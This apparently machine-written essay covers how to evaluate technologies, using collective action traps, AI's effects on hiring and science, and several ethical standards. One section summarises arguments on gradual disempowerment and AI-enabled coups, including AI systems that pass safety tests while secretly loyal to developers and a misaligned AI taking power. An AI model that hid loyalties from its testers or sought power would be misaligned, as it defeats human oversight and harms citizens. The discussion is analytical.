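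Some people who want an option want it very badly. In 2014 Brittany Maynard, a 29-year-old with terminal brain cancer, moved from California to Oregon so that a doctor could legally help her to die. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* cites her case in reply to Velleman, as an example of a competent adult deciding about her own future. Velleman agrees that some patients rightly welcome the option but doubts that any general rule could identify them. *Against the Right to Die* supports, at most, letting doctors offer euthanasia without giving patients a right to it. That spares some patients the burden of choosing, but someone in Maynard's position would have to find a doctor who agreed.

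If an option is valuable enough, the new expectations it creates are also a poor reason to reject it. Household machines may have created pressure on women to have careers, but it would be strange to conclude that women were better off when housework left them no time for one. Taken alone, Velleman's argument would count against almost any new freedom that other people might expect someone to use.

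It may be possible to reduce the pressure and keep the machine. Danaher and Sætra note that some countries have made it illegal for managers to expect answers to emails outside working hours. These laws give employees back part of the excuse that the mobile phone took away. They work because an employer's demands are visible and a court can punish them. No law can stop patients from suspecting that their families are tired of caring for them, so Velleman's objection is stronger there than for office email.

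The strength of these arguments against a particular machine therefore depends on how many people want the option, how much they would lose without it, and how much everyone else would lose by refusing it.

### The changed options for a companion chatbot

The table applies this to an invented companion chatbot. For a monthly fee, it talks to users like a friend, remembers what they have told it and messages them if they have been silent for a day. The entries compare users with the same people if the chatbot did not exist. They are predictions that an evaluator would have to check with trials and surveys.

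| Person | Option | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely user | Talk about a problem at 3 a.m. | Must wake someone up | Costs the monthly fee | Gains |
| Lonely user | Spend a day without contact | Happens by default | Must ignore or turn off messages | Pays more |
| Attached user | Stop paying for companionship | Has nothing to cancel | Must give up a companion | Pays more |
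| Friend who used to get the 3 a.m. calls | Sleep through the night | Must refuse to help | Can rely on the chatbot to listen | Gains |
| Friend who does not use it | See the user on a free evening | Competes with other plans | Also competes with the chatbot | May lose |
| User's partner | Keep a secret told to the user | Must trust the user | Must also trust the company | Pays more |
| Isolated person who refuses to use it | Get a visit from a council volunteer | Can ask for one | May be unable to get one if the council pays for chatbots instead | May lose |
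| Company | Persuade a lonely person to buy something | Must advertise | Can suggest it in conversation | Gains |

The partner belongs in the table even if they never open the app, because the user may tell the chatbot about their quarrels, health or money. The isolated person's loss would come from the council's decision, but the chatbot might have made cutting the visits look acceptable. A different design would change some of the entries. For example, if the chatbot never sent the first message, the lonely user could again spend a day without contact by default, and could still talk to it at 3 a.m.

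## Working out what happens when many people use it

The entries for the companion chatbot compare individuals with and without the machine. One user who stays in on a Friday to talk to a chatbot affects only a few friends. If half the town stays in, the choir may close, and people who never wanted a chatbot may have nowhere to go that evening. An evaluator who multiplies the effect on one user by the number of users will miss this, because earlier users change the town that later users live in.

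### A new road that makes every journey longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow down all the traffic in a network. In a standard example, 4,000 people drive from a suburb to a business district every morning, through either A or B. Each route has a narrow road and a wide one. A narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, while a wide road always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B.

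The drivers split evenly, so every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching. Then the city opens a link road from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, still less than the 45 minutes a wide one takes. So each driver does best to use the link, whatever the others do. Once they all use it, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

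Every driver now loses 15 minutes a day, though each has full control of the car, knows the roads and picks the fastest route. The city could undo this loss by closing the link, but no driver can undo it alone.

The link's effect depends heavily on the number of drivers. Without the link, *n* drivers each need 45 + *n*/200 minutes. With it, they each need *n*/50 minutes, until the journey reaches 90 minutes at 4,500 drivers. As the number of drivers rises further, the journey stays at 90 minutes for a while because some drivers return to the old routes.

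| Drivers | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link | Effect of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 15 faster |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 15 slower |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 22.5 slower |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 15 slower |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | None |

A trial with 2,000 drivers would have made the link look very successful. The worst case is 4,500 drivers, when the link makes journeys take a third longer. Mathematicians have proved that a new road can't lengthen journeys by more than that if delays rise linearly with traffic.

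Some evidence from real cities supports Braess's paradox. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway. But some trips disappear when a road closes. After a fire destroyed a bridge in the French city of Rouen in 2012, fewer cars in total crossed the city's bridges over the next two years. Fewer trips also mean faster traffic, so when traffic speeds up after a road closes, Braess's paradox is not necessarily the reason. The lost trips may also have been worth something to the people who used to make them.

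Another machine works like the link road only if it has the same features:

- Each person does better by using the machine, given what everyone else is doing.
- Each use costs other people something, and the user does not pay for it.
- At the scale on which people really use the machine, those costs add up to more than the gains.
- No authority, price or agreement makes users take the costs into account.

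In this example, the right baseline is the 65 minutes everyone needed before the switch. Once everyone has switched, users of the link need 80 minutes and anyone who refuses needs 85. An evaluator who compared only those two times could easily conclude that the link saves 5 minutes, when both journeys have become slower.

### What students would pay to leave social media together

Economists often value a free app by asking how much money someone would need to give it up while everyone else keeps it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with the case where the user's fellow students leave too.

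The researchers recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and the final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while others stayed on. Then they said how much they would need if the other participating students at their university were also paid to leave. Finally, they chose whether all of these students, including themselves, should leave, and could either ask for money or offer to pay for this. The researchers promised to carry out some of the choices, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

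| Average value to users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while others are offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Having everyone leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay something to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody did. By their definitions, the gap between the top and bottom rows is the cost of being the one person left out, which for TikTok is $55 + $24 = $79. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

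The students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. On average, they gave the Instagram version a 45% chance. Those who thought it more likely were even keener to have everyone leave, so doubt probably does not explain the result.

A bigger problem is that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined. If the study had included everyone, the $6 average for Instagram might well have changed sign. The TikTok average is further from zero, so its sign is less likely to have changed.

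The researchers also asked the same questions about navigation apps, which people can stop using without being socially excluded. Users valued these apps less when asked about everyone leaving than when asked about leaving alone, but the value stayed large and positive. So the method does not classify every product as a trap. The drop suggests, though, that something besides the fear of exclusion lowers the answers, such as a dislike of seeing other people on their phones.

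### Application letters after AI could write them

A job application letter can help an employer even if the employer doesn't care about writing. A good letter takes effort, and a worker who understands the job finds it easier to write one. Economists call such a letter a signal, and it stops working if everyone can produce a good one without effort.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the hiring site Freelancer.com. They used a language model to score how well each cover letter fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting the asking price by $26, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. Higher-scoring letters also predicted that the worker would finish the job. After AI writing tools spread, employers were willing to pay much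 less for a well-fitted letter, and the letters no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. AI may not have caused all of the increase, but a worker who stopped using the tool would still be competing with more applications.

To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the letters from it. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%. Employers come out slightly ahead, because lower wages make up for weaker workers, and the combined value to workers and employers falls by 1%. Unlike the link road, this change leaves some people better off and causes only a small overall loss, most of which falls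 on the able workers.

These results are for a market with no signals at all, but employers may find new ones. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same website responded after it introduced its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. This effect spilled over to applicants who kept writing their own letters, because employers could not tell which letters were written without the tool.

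Employers relied more on workers' past records instead, and the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, although their data cover only about five months after the launch. The shift may still favour established workers over newcomers, because a talented beginner has no record to show and can no longer make up for it with a good letter.

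Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the letter. Employers filling permanent jobs can interview applicants and call referees, so the effect there may be quite different.

### Productive scientists and narrower science

Something similar may be happening in research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects about 1.4 years sooner. The differences in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers,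 which suggests that ambitious scientists being quicker to adopt new tools is not the whole explanation.

Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of the work by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then compared how wide an area samples of papers with and without AI covered. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower area. Scientists also engaged 22% less with one another's work when it involved AI. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best on topics with plenty of data, so researchers who use it concentrate on those topics.

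This is weaker evidence of a collective loss than the title suggests. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they can be narrower than other papers without narrowing science as a whole, if they add to the work scientists would have done anyway. They reduce the range of topics studied only if their authors would otherwise have worked on something more unusual, and comparing AI papers with other papers cannot show whether that is so. Most of the papers also date from before today's language models, and the paper presents its results for generative AI as preliminary.

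*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), by contrast, found that research using AI was more novel and more cited than other research, and that results were strong where scientists adapted AI to their own field. The two findings are compatible, because each paper can contain something new while scientists crowd into the same few areas. An evaluator who looked only at single papers or careers would see the gains but miss any crowding.

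### Mathematicians racing one another

Mathematicians may now be in a trap of this kind. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) describes their use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest collective action problem. Credit for a theorem goes to whoever publishes it first, so a mathematician who wants a job has an incentive to solve as many important problems as possible with AI and spend little time explaining the solutions well. Once some people do this, the others have to do the same or see someone else publish their results. Harlev, a doctoral student, spent three weeks with an adviser improving a proof found with AI, and partway through grew anxious that somebody else would publish the result first.

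In the fields most affected, such as combinatorics, the number of new papers posted each month has almost doubled since 2025. This makes the pressure plausible but does not establish a trap, because mathematicians might still prefer this world to one without AI. A race can also be bad for the racers but good for everyone else, as when companies compete on price. People who need a theorem may benefit from the race even if it is stressful for mathematicians.

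Researchers could adapt the questions about TikTok for mathematicians. They could ask how much mathematicians would need to be paid to give up AI for a year on their own, and how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to have the whole field give it up. If most wanted money in the first case and offered it in the second, AI would be a trap for mathematicians. The researchers would still have to count the value to other people of the theorems that would go unproved without AI.

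### How conferences have responded

The growing number of papers also burdens reviewers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasoning of the committee that selects papers for a leading conference in theoretical computer science. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem. Authors gain from each extra submission, while reviewers do most of the extra work. The conference lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years.

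Under the new rules, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors give their names, post their papers publicly and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The talk serves much the same purpose as the application letter did before ChatGPT. It takes effort, and it is easier for someone who understands the work. The signal is imperfect because an author could read out an AI-written explanation, and a good mathematician may be a bad speaker. Using real names may also help people who are already well known.

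Even with the new rules, the committee received more than the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions it had expected. Nobody knows how many there would have been without them. The committee will announce its decisions in February 2027, and until then it is too early to say whether the rules help it choose better papers.

ICLR, a machine learning conference, chose different limits for 2027. Any author may submit up to 20 papers, but a team with no member experienced enough to review for the conference may submit only one. At the previous conference, such teams wrote about 20% of the submissions. Reviewers accepted their papers at about half the usual rate, but many of the papers were excellent. The organisers admit that the limit will hurt some good researchers and could tempt qualified reviewers to put their names on papers they did not work on, but they think the old system would be worse for most authors.

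Both conferences, like the employers on Freelancer.com, have had to find another way to tell good work from bad now that polished text is easy to produce. In each case, the solution may make it harder for an unknown person to get noticed. The evaluation of the machine should include this drawback, even if the new rules work.

### Whether a whole society could lose its influence

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that something similar to what happens in hiring and publishing could happen to a whole society, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, incentives could pull the economy, culture and the state away from what people want, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

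Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The argument is that if AI does more of the work, those who run these institutions have less reason to care what people want. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story of how this might work. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers soon let it do most of their job. Automated companies are faster and cheaper, so those that insist on human staff go out of business. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another, because people slow them down. Eventually a group of them can mine, build, transport and generate power without human help. For years, life improves for most people. By the time the companies start to use up farmland and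 water, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot agree on how to shut them down.

The early part of the story closely resembles the link road. Each company gains by automating, which puts pressure on its rivals, and a company that refuses goes under. The claim that nobody would be able to stop the process once it became harmful is doubtful. Companies have owners and need land and permits. People who lose their jobs may still have votes, savings and the protection of the courts, so they could lose bargaining power at work without losing all influence.

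Votes and courts may count for less if a government no longer depends on its citizens. Some states funded by oil rather than taxes give their people very little say. But Norway is also rich in oil and is a healthy democracy, so the outcome depends heavily on a country's existing institutions.

Control also fails in the story in a way that is easy to overlook. Auditors cannot follow what the automated companies are doing, and even their boards no longer know whose interests they serve. By then, tracing has failed, because nobody understands the systems well enough to answer for them. Strict requirements for meaningful human control might therefore stop the process halfway, but they would not keep it from starting, since a board that understands its software perfectly can still have to automate to survive.

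Some criticism of the wider idea of losing control to AI was published before Kulveit's argument but is also relevant to it. Chin and colleagues cite Lee's 2021 objection that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The objection has some support, since nobody planned the industrial revolution, but people can lose some of their influence without ever having been fully in charge. They also cite Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that control is not always good. This is a useful warning against treating every loss of human influence as a harm. For example, a patient may be better off if a hospital's managers have less influence over the diagnosis.

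Chin and colleagues themselves point out that losing control at one level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. Submissions can overwhelm a conference while the research community keeps the power to change its rules, as STOC has done.

Gradual disempowerment is possible, and the individual steps are believable. But the evidence from hiring and science is far too weak to support the whole sequence. The effects are modest, and nothing in the studies suggests that they reinforce one another across a society. Evaluating one machine can't settle the question either, but evaluators can record whether it makes an institution less dependent on the people it is supposed to serve, so that others can later study many such records together.

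### When people adjust too slowly

The general reply to all these worries is that people adapt. They find new market signals, change their customs, and write new rules for their institutions. There is good evidence for this. Employers on Freelancer.com began giving less weight to letters within a month of the new tool's launch, and STOC changed its rules in time for its next conference. An evaluator who assumes that people will keep behaving as they do today will overestimate many harms.

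Whether people adapt in time depends partly on how quickly use of the machine spreads. Suppose the number of users doubles every six months, and people take two years after first noticing a problem to agree on a rule and put it into effect. By then there will be 2⁴ = 16 times as many users. If the number doubles only every two years, there will be twice as many.

The speed of the damage matters less when people can undo it. Critch and Russell recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. No one could have written a new rule in that time, but people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. By contrast, a fishery that was emptied over decades may never recover.

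People also cannot respond to a harm they do not notice. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. The amount in a single meal is too small for anyone to feel, but eating lead over many years can damage people's minds. Regulators dealt with this by testing food, which diners could not do themselves. A slow decline in the quality of the people a company hires, or in the range of questions scientists ask, would be just as hard for any one person to see.

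In other cases, everyone can see the problem, but the people best placed to fix it profit from it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so that a teenager with an Android phone stands out. Such a company has no reason to make it easier for its customers to leave.

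The longer people wait to change a widely used technology, the more they have to change. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, compares such a technology to a snowball rolling downhill. People build policies and institutions around it until they accept it as a fact of life, as they have with cars. Kuilman suggests, among other things, limiting how many people may use a system so that it stays easier to change. But a limit would also deny the system to people who could benefit from it, and a service such as a telephone network is of little use if few people have it.

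Timely adjustment is most likely when someone outside the competition sets its rewards. A mathematician who slows down alone may lose a job to a faster rival, but a hiring committee can start rewarding clear explanation this year, whatever other committees do. Harlev therefore urges committees, journals and conferences to change now what they reward rather than wait for the whole profession to agree. A city council can close the link road to drivers, but a machine used across many countries may have no equivalent authority over it.

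## Choosing the standard for good and bad effects

Every driver on the link road wanted a shorter journey, so 80 minutes was clearly worse than 65. Most machines are harder to judge because they help some people and harm others, or bring in money while taking away something people cannot buy back, such as privacy. An evaluator therefore needs a standard, which is a rule about which effects count and how much.

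Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, uses the example of a government in a pandemic to show how much depends on the standard. The government can impose a full lockdown, a partial one or none. Van de Poel assumes, for simplicity, that it knows exactly how each would affect hospitals, the economy and people's mental health. People who agree on these effects can still choose differently. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, chooses the partial lockdown. Someone who gives special weight to the most vulnerable, such as elderly people who are already ill, chooses the full one. A libertarian, who wants as few limits on freedom as possible, chooses none.

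### A warehouse with no unobserved time

The same thing can happen with a machine. Suppose a warehouse with 100 workers installs cameras and software that record what each worker does every minute of a shift, including breaks. The managers understand the tool, decide what it records and answer for how they use it, so it is under meaningful human control.

The tool raises the value of the warehouse's output by $600,000 a year, after subtracting the tool's own cost. The owners pay each worker a yearly bonus of $2,000 from this and keep the rest. The workers say they would each need $4,000 a year, on average, to make up for having no unobserved time. The table shows the yearly effects with the current bonus and with a hypothetical bonus of $5,000.

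| | Bonus of $2,000 | Bonus of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| All 100 workers | −$200,000 | +$100,000 |
| Owners | +$400,000 | +$100,000 |
| Everyone | +$200,000 | +$200,000 |

### Total welfare and cost–benefit analysis

One standard is total welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes. Since welfare is hard to measure, governments often use cost–benefit analysis instead. They express each effect in money, multiply uncertain effects by their probability and add everything up. The monitoring tool passes this test, with a net gain of $200,000 a year. The size of the bonus doesn't change the result, because the bonus only moves money from the owners to the workers.

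Van de Poel lists a lenient and a strict version of this test. In the lenient version, the benefits only have to outweigh the harms. In the strict version, there must also be no better way to achieve the same ends. Suppose a milder tool switches off during breaks and for ten minutes in every hour. It raises output by $500,000, and the workers would need only $1,000 each to put up with it, so the net gain is $400,000. The original tool then passes the lenient test but fails the strict one.

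The best-known objection to cost–benefit analysis is that it ignores who gains and who loses. The values it assigns to effects also depend on how much money people have. If the evaluator asked what the workers would pay to stop the monitoring, they might offer only $1,000 each because they could not afford more. The tool's net gain would then appear to be $500,000.

### Priority to the worse off

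Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. An evaluator can apply this view by giving less weight to a richer person's dollars. Suppose the owners earn four times as much as the workers, and each of their dollars counts for a quarter as much. With the $2,000 bonus, the owners' gain counts as $100,000 against the workers' loss of $200,000, so the tool fails. With the $5,000 bonus, both groups gain, so the tool passes.

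The weight is hard to choose because nothing about the warehouse shows which one is right. If an owner's dollar counted for more than half as much as a worker's dollar, the tool would pass even with the smaller bonus. In the most extreme version, only the worst-off person counts, so a tiny loss to that person outweighs any gain to everyone else. But if the extra output let the warehouse hire ten unemployed people who were worse off than its current workers, their gain might be enough to justify the tool.

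### Capabilities

Someone can have more money and still be less able to live as they want. The economist Amartya Sen therefore proposed judging people's situation by their capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines these as what people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting an education or travelling. It uses the term "conversion factors" for the conditions that affect whether someone can turn resources into a capability. For example, how much a bicycle helps someone get around depends on whether they can ride it and have a decent road.

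To apply this standard, an evaluator must decide which capabilities matter and how they should be distributed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum derives a list of central capabilities from human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. Her list includes bodily health, play and the ability to form relationships.

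Suppose ten of the warehouse workers have bad backs and need to lie down for a few minutes at unpredictable times. Currently, they can do this without telling anyone. With the tool, they would have to explain every pause to a manager, and some would work through the pain instead. For the other 90, the tool might be only a nuisance. If the tool pushes the ten below an acceptable minimum for health, it fails, even with the $5,000 bonus. But the bonus might also let some workers see a dentist for the first time, and the evaluator would have to weigh that gain in health against the loss.

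The philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken, who has applied the approach to technology, recommends looking closely at a machine's design and then at the social arrangements around it. In the warehouse, a small design change, such as not recording pauses of less than ten minutes, might solve the problem, but it would not help if managers still punished workers for low output.

People disagree about who should choose the list of capabilities. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns notes that Nussbaum defends a fairly detailed list of ten, while Sen does not think philosophers should draw one up. The philosopher Alison Jaggar has also criticized Nussbaum's version for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*.

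### Freedom as non-domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take their interests into account. They can be unfree even if that person never uses the power. A slave whose kind master lets them do as they please is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

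Suppose the warehouse's contract lets managers dismiss anyone who is idle without a reason for more than five minutes, and the tool shows that 90 of the 100 workers are idle that long without a reason at least once a month. The managers are easygoing and dismiss only two people a year. Someone counting dismissals would find two people harmed a year. By Pettit's standard, the tool makes 90 people dependent on their managers' goodwill, since any of them could lose their job if a manager took a dislike to them.

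A higher bonus would not change this, but the tool might pass if managers had to give reasons for each dismissal and workers could appeal to an independent panel, even if it still recorded just as much. Van de Poel lists a similar principle, proposed by Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, that imposing a risk is acceptable to the extent that it does not give one person arbitrary power over another's safe options.

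The main difficulty is that almost everyone has some power over others. A few strong neighbours could gang up on a weaker one, and no law can make this impossible. An evaluator therefore has to decide how well protected people must be before they count as free.

### AI that obeys only a few people

Pettit's standard explains how better control of a machine can make a society worse. In the warehouse, a tool that often mixed up workers would give managers less power, because they couldn't trust its records. The same is true of AI in governments and armies, where much more is at stake.

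*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup attempt by hardliners in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Leaders who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them would not face that obstacle.

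Refusal can give a lot of protection, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a coup needs 20 commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it, the chance that all 20 do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI systems that always obey replace the commanders, the chance is 100%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plotter still has to worry that some will refuse.

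Davidson and his co-authors describe two other dangers. Developers could secretly build AI systems that pass safety tests but are loyal to the developers themselves, and a few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Their proposed safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties, rules against using AI to seize power, and giving several independent groups access to the best systems.

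The argument is a forecast about AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. Courts, voters and rival agencies might still stop a coup, but the argument shows that obedience to the person in charge is not always desirable. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader observed that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, alignment would seem to have worked. The reader also thought that such a plot would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, since the plotters would have to trust it and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

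An AI system that refused to help with a coup would be less obedient, but it might track the moral reasons of citizens better. It would therefore be under better meaningful human control, on a broad reading of tracking. But a system that can refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one by mistake, for example when a government has to respond quickly to an attack.

### Rights that benefits cannot outweigh

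On some views, people have moral rights, whether or not the law recognises them, that nobody may violate to gain greater benefits. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights "side constraints". An evaluator who accepts them first checks whether a machine violates any, and considers its benefits only if it does not. If the warehouse's cameras also covered the toilets, the tool would fail this check whether it raised output by $600,000 or $60 million.

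People can often waive a right, so the workers might make some monitoring acceptable by agreeing to it. But their agreement means little if they would lose their jobs by refusing. And if 99 workers agree and one refuses, the cameras cannot easily leave that person out. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that letting everyone veto whatever affects them would lead to a "society of stalemates", in which people could do very little together.

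The best-known difficulty with absolute rights is risk. Someone who drives to work exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death, and a strict right not to be put at risk would forbid this. Kant held that nobody may use another person merely as a means, and Van de Poel asks how a follower of Kant should judge an action with a 1% chance of doing so. If a 1% chance is acceptable but a 50% chance is not, someone has to set a limit in between, which is hard to do without considering the action's benefits.

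### What to do when the standards disagree

A government may find several of these standards plausible. One popular proposal is to score each option under each moral theory, multiply each score by one's confidence in that theory and add up the results. In van de Poel's lockdown example, the government has 30% confidence in utilitarianism, 50% in the theory that protects the vulnerable and 20% in libertarianism. The full lockdown gets 31 points and the other two options get 26 each.

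This result depends on a scale that nobody knows how to set. Doubling all the libertarian scores leaves the libertarian ranking of the options unchanged, but having no lockdown then scores highest, with 38 points to 31 for a full lockdown. The result also changes with the decision rule. Following only the theory one finds most plausible leads to a full lockdown, while avoiding the option with the worst possible score leads to no lockdown.

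Van de Poel also objects that a government could not properly justify a lockdown by pointing to such a sum, because citizens are entitled to know the reasons for the lockdown. Van de Poel therefore prefers open deliberation in which people treat the theories as sources of different reasons that may all be relevant. Deliberation is less precise than a formula, and two careful groups could reach different conclusions, but it encourages people to look for better options. For example, the milder monitoring tool with a $2,000 bonus would leave each worker $1,000 better off and the owners $300,000 better off. It would also give workers back some unobserved time, and with an appeals panel it might pass all five tests.

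### Acceptance and acceptability

Asking people whether they accept the machine shows only whether they put up with it. It doesn't establish acceptability, which is whether they have good moral reason to. *Ethics of radioactive waste management* (Taebi, 2017) gives the example of a planned uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana. The developers asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them what kind of plant it was or giving them an assessment of the risks. They also did not consider the opinions of the people living closest to the proposed sites. Any acceptance they obtained this way was very weak evidence that the plant was acceptable.

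Even well-informed acceptance can leave people out. Taebi points out that some risks cross borders or last for generations, so many of those affected have no say. Payment also complicates acceptance, because it can be fair compensation for a burden or a way to exploit people who badly need the money. A $5,000 bonus could be either, depending on whether workers could turn it down and keep their jobs.

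People may also accept something that hardly any of them like. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) describes how a norm can survive because everyone wrongly believes that the others approve of it. In some countries where female genital cutting is widespread, surveys have found little personal support for it. Similarly, each warehouse worker might hate the cameras but say nothing because nobody else seems to mind. A secret ballot would reveal the dislike that a count of complaints would miss.

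The opposite mistake is to dismiss what people think. Residents may reject a safe machine because it is unfamiliar, but they may also know about problems that experts have missed. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016), Taebi argues that ethical analysis and evidence about people's opinions are each incomplete without the other. To combine them, Taebi suggests John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their judgements about particular cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit together.

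### When a machine changes the values used to judge it

All these standards become harder to apply if the machine changes what people value. The contraceptive pill is a well-known example of a technology that did this. It reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, when the prevailing morality still condemned sex outside marriage, and by 1976 about 40% of Dutch women used it. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes how chastity and fidelity gave way in public debate to privacy and reproductive autonomy. In the United States, the proportion of people who saw nothing wrong with premarital sex rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s, according to *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022).

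The pill was only one cause. Dutch people's private values had begun to change before it arrived, and Hopster and colleagues also mention growing individualism and the rising number of women in paid work. But the pill made it easier to act on the new values. Van de Poel adds that women could take it for medical reasons, which made it less taboo than condoms.

An evaluator in 1963 who used the prevailing values would have counted an increase in sex outside marriage as a serious harm. Most people today would count it as harmless, or as part of a gain in freedom. The advantage of judging by the earlier values is that people hold them when they have to decide, before the machine has influenced them. But this can preserve old prejudices, and it would have given too little weight to women's wish to control their own lives.

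People's later values can reflect experience that nobody had at the start. Van de Poel suggests thinking of values as beliefs about what is good, which people can have better reasons to hold after they have lived with a technology. The danger is that using a machine can change people's values so that they approve of it. After ten years of monitoring, the warehouse workers might have forgotten what unobserved time was like and ask for only $500 a year to give it up. The tool's net gain would then appear to rise from $200,000 to $550,000, although the tool had not improved.

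An evaluator could instead count only what matters under both sets of values. Hopster and colleagues note that the pill raises the risk of a stroke and often leaves women with sole responsibility for contraception. People in 1963 and today would both count strokes as a harm and women's ability to avoid a dangerous pregnancy as a benefit. The resulting verdict is more stable, but it leaves out sexual freedom, which the two generations disagree about most. It would also still reflect any prejudice that both generations share.

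The shared values are a good place to start. Where people's values have changed, it helps to ask why. A change deserves more trust if it came from new information or from experience of both ways of living, and less if people just lost the alternative. Workers who have spent years both with and without monitoring are therefore better judges than those who have known only one. This test is not conclusive, since people with the same experience can still disagree. Van de Poel also warns that explaining why values changed does not settle whether the change was progress, regress, neither or too uncertain to judge.

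Changing values can also make predictions wrong. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because they did not want to contribute to abortions. They hoped the pill would reduce the number of abortions, but the rate hardly changed. According to one explanation that Van de Poel reports, people came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, so they were less willing to accept an accidental one.

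Sometimes a machine leaves people without enough common ground to judge it. Nickel and colleagues think that disruptive technologies make people uncertain about what is right, which leads them to investigate and argue. Lane (2025), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, replies that heated argument is a normal part of moral progress. Lane thinks the deeper disruption comes when people no longer share the basic judgements that make argument possible. For example, two people cannot usefully debate how to treat a patient on a ventilator if they do not agree on what it means to be alive. If Lane is right, earlier and later values may have too little in common for an evaluator to rely on.

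### The objection from paternalism

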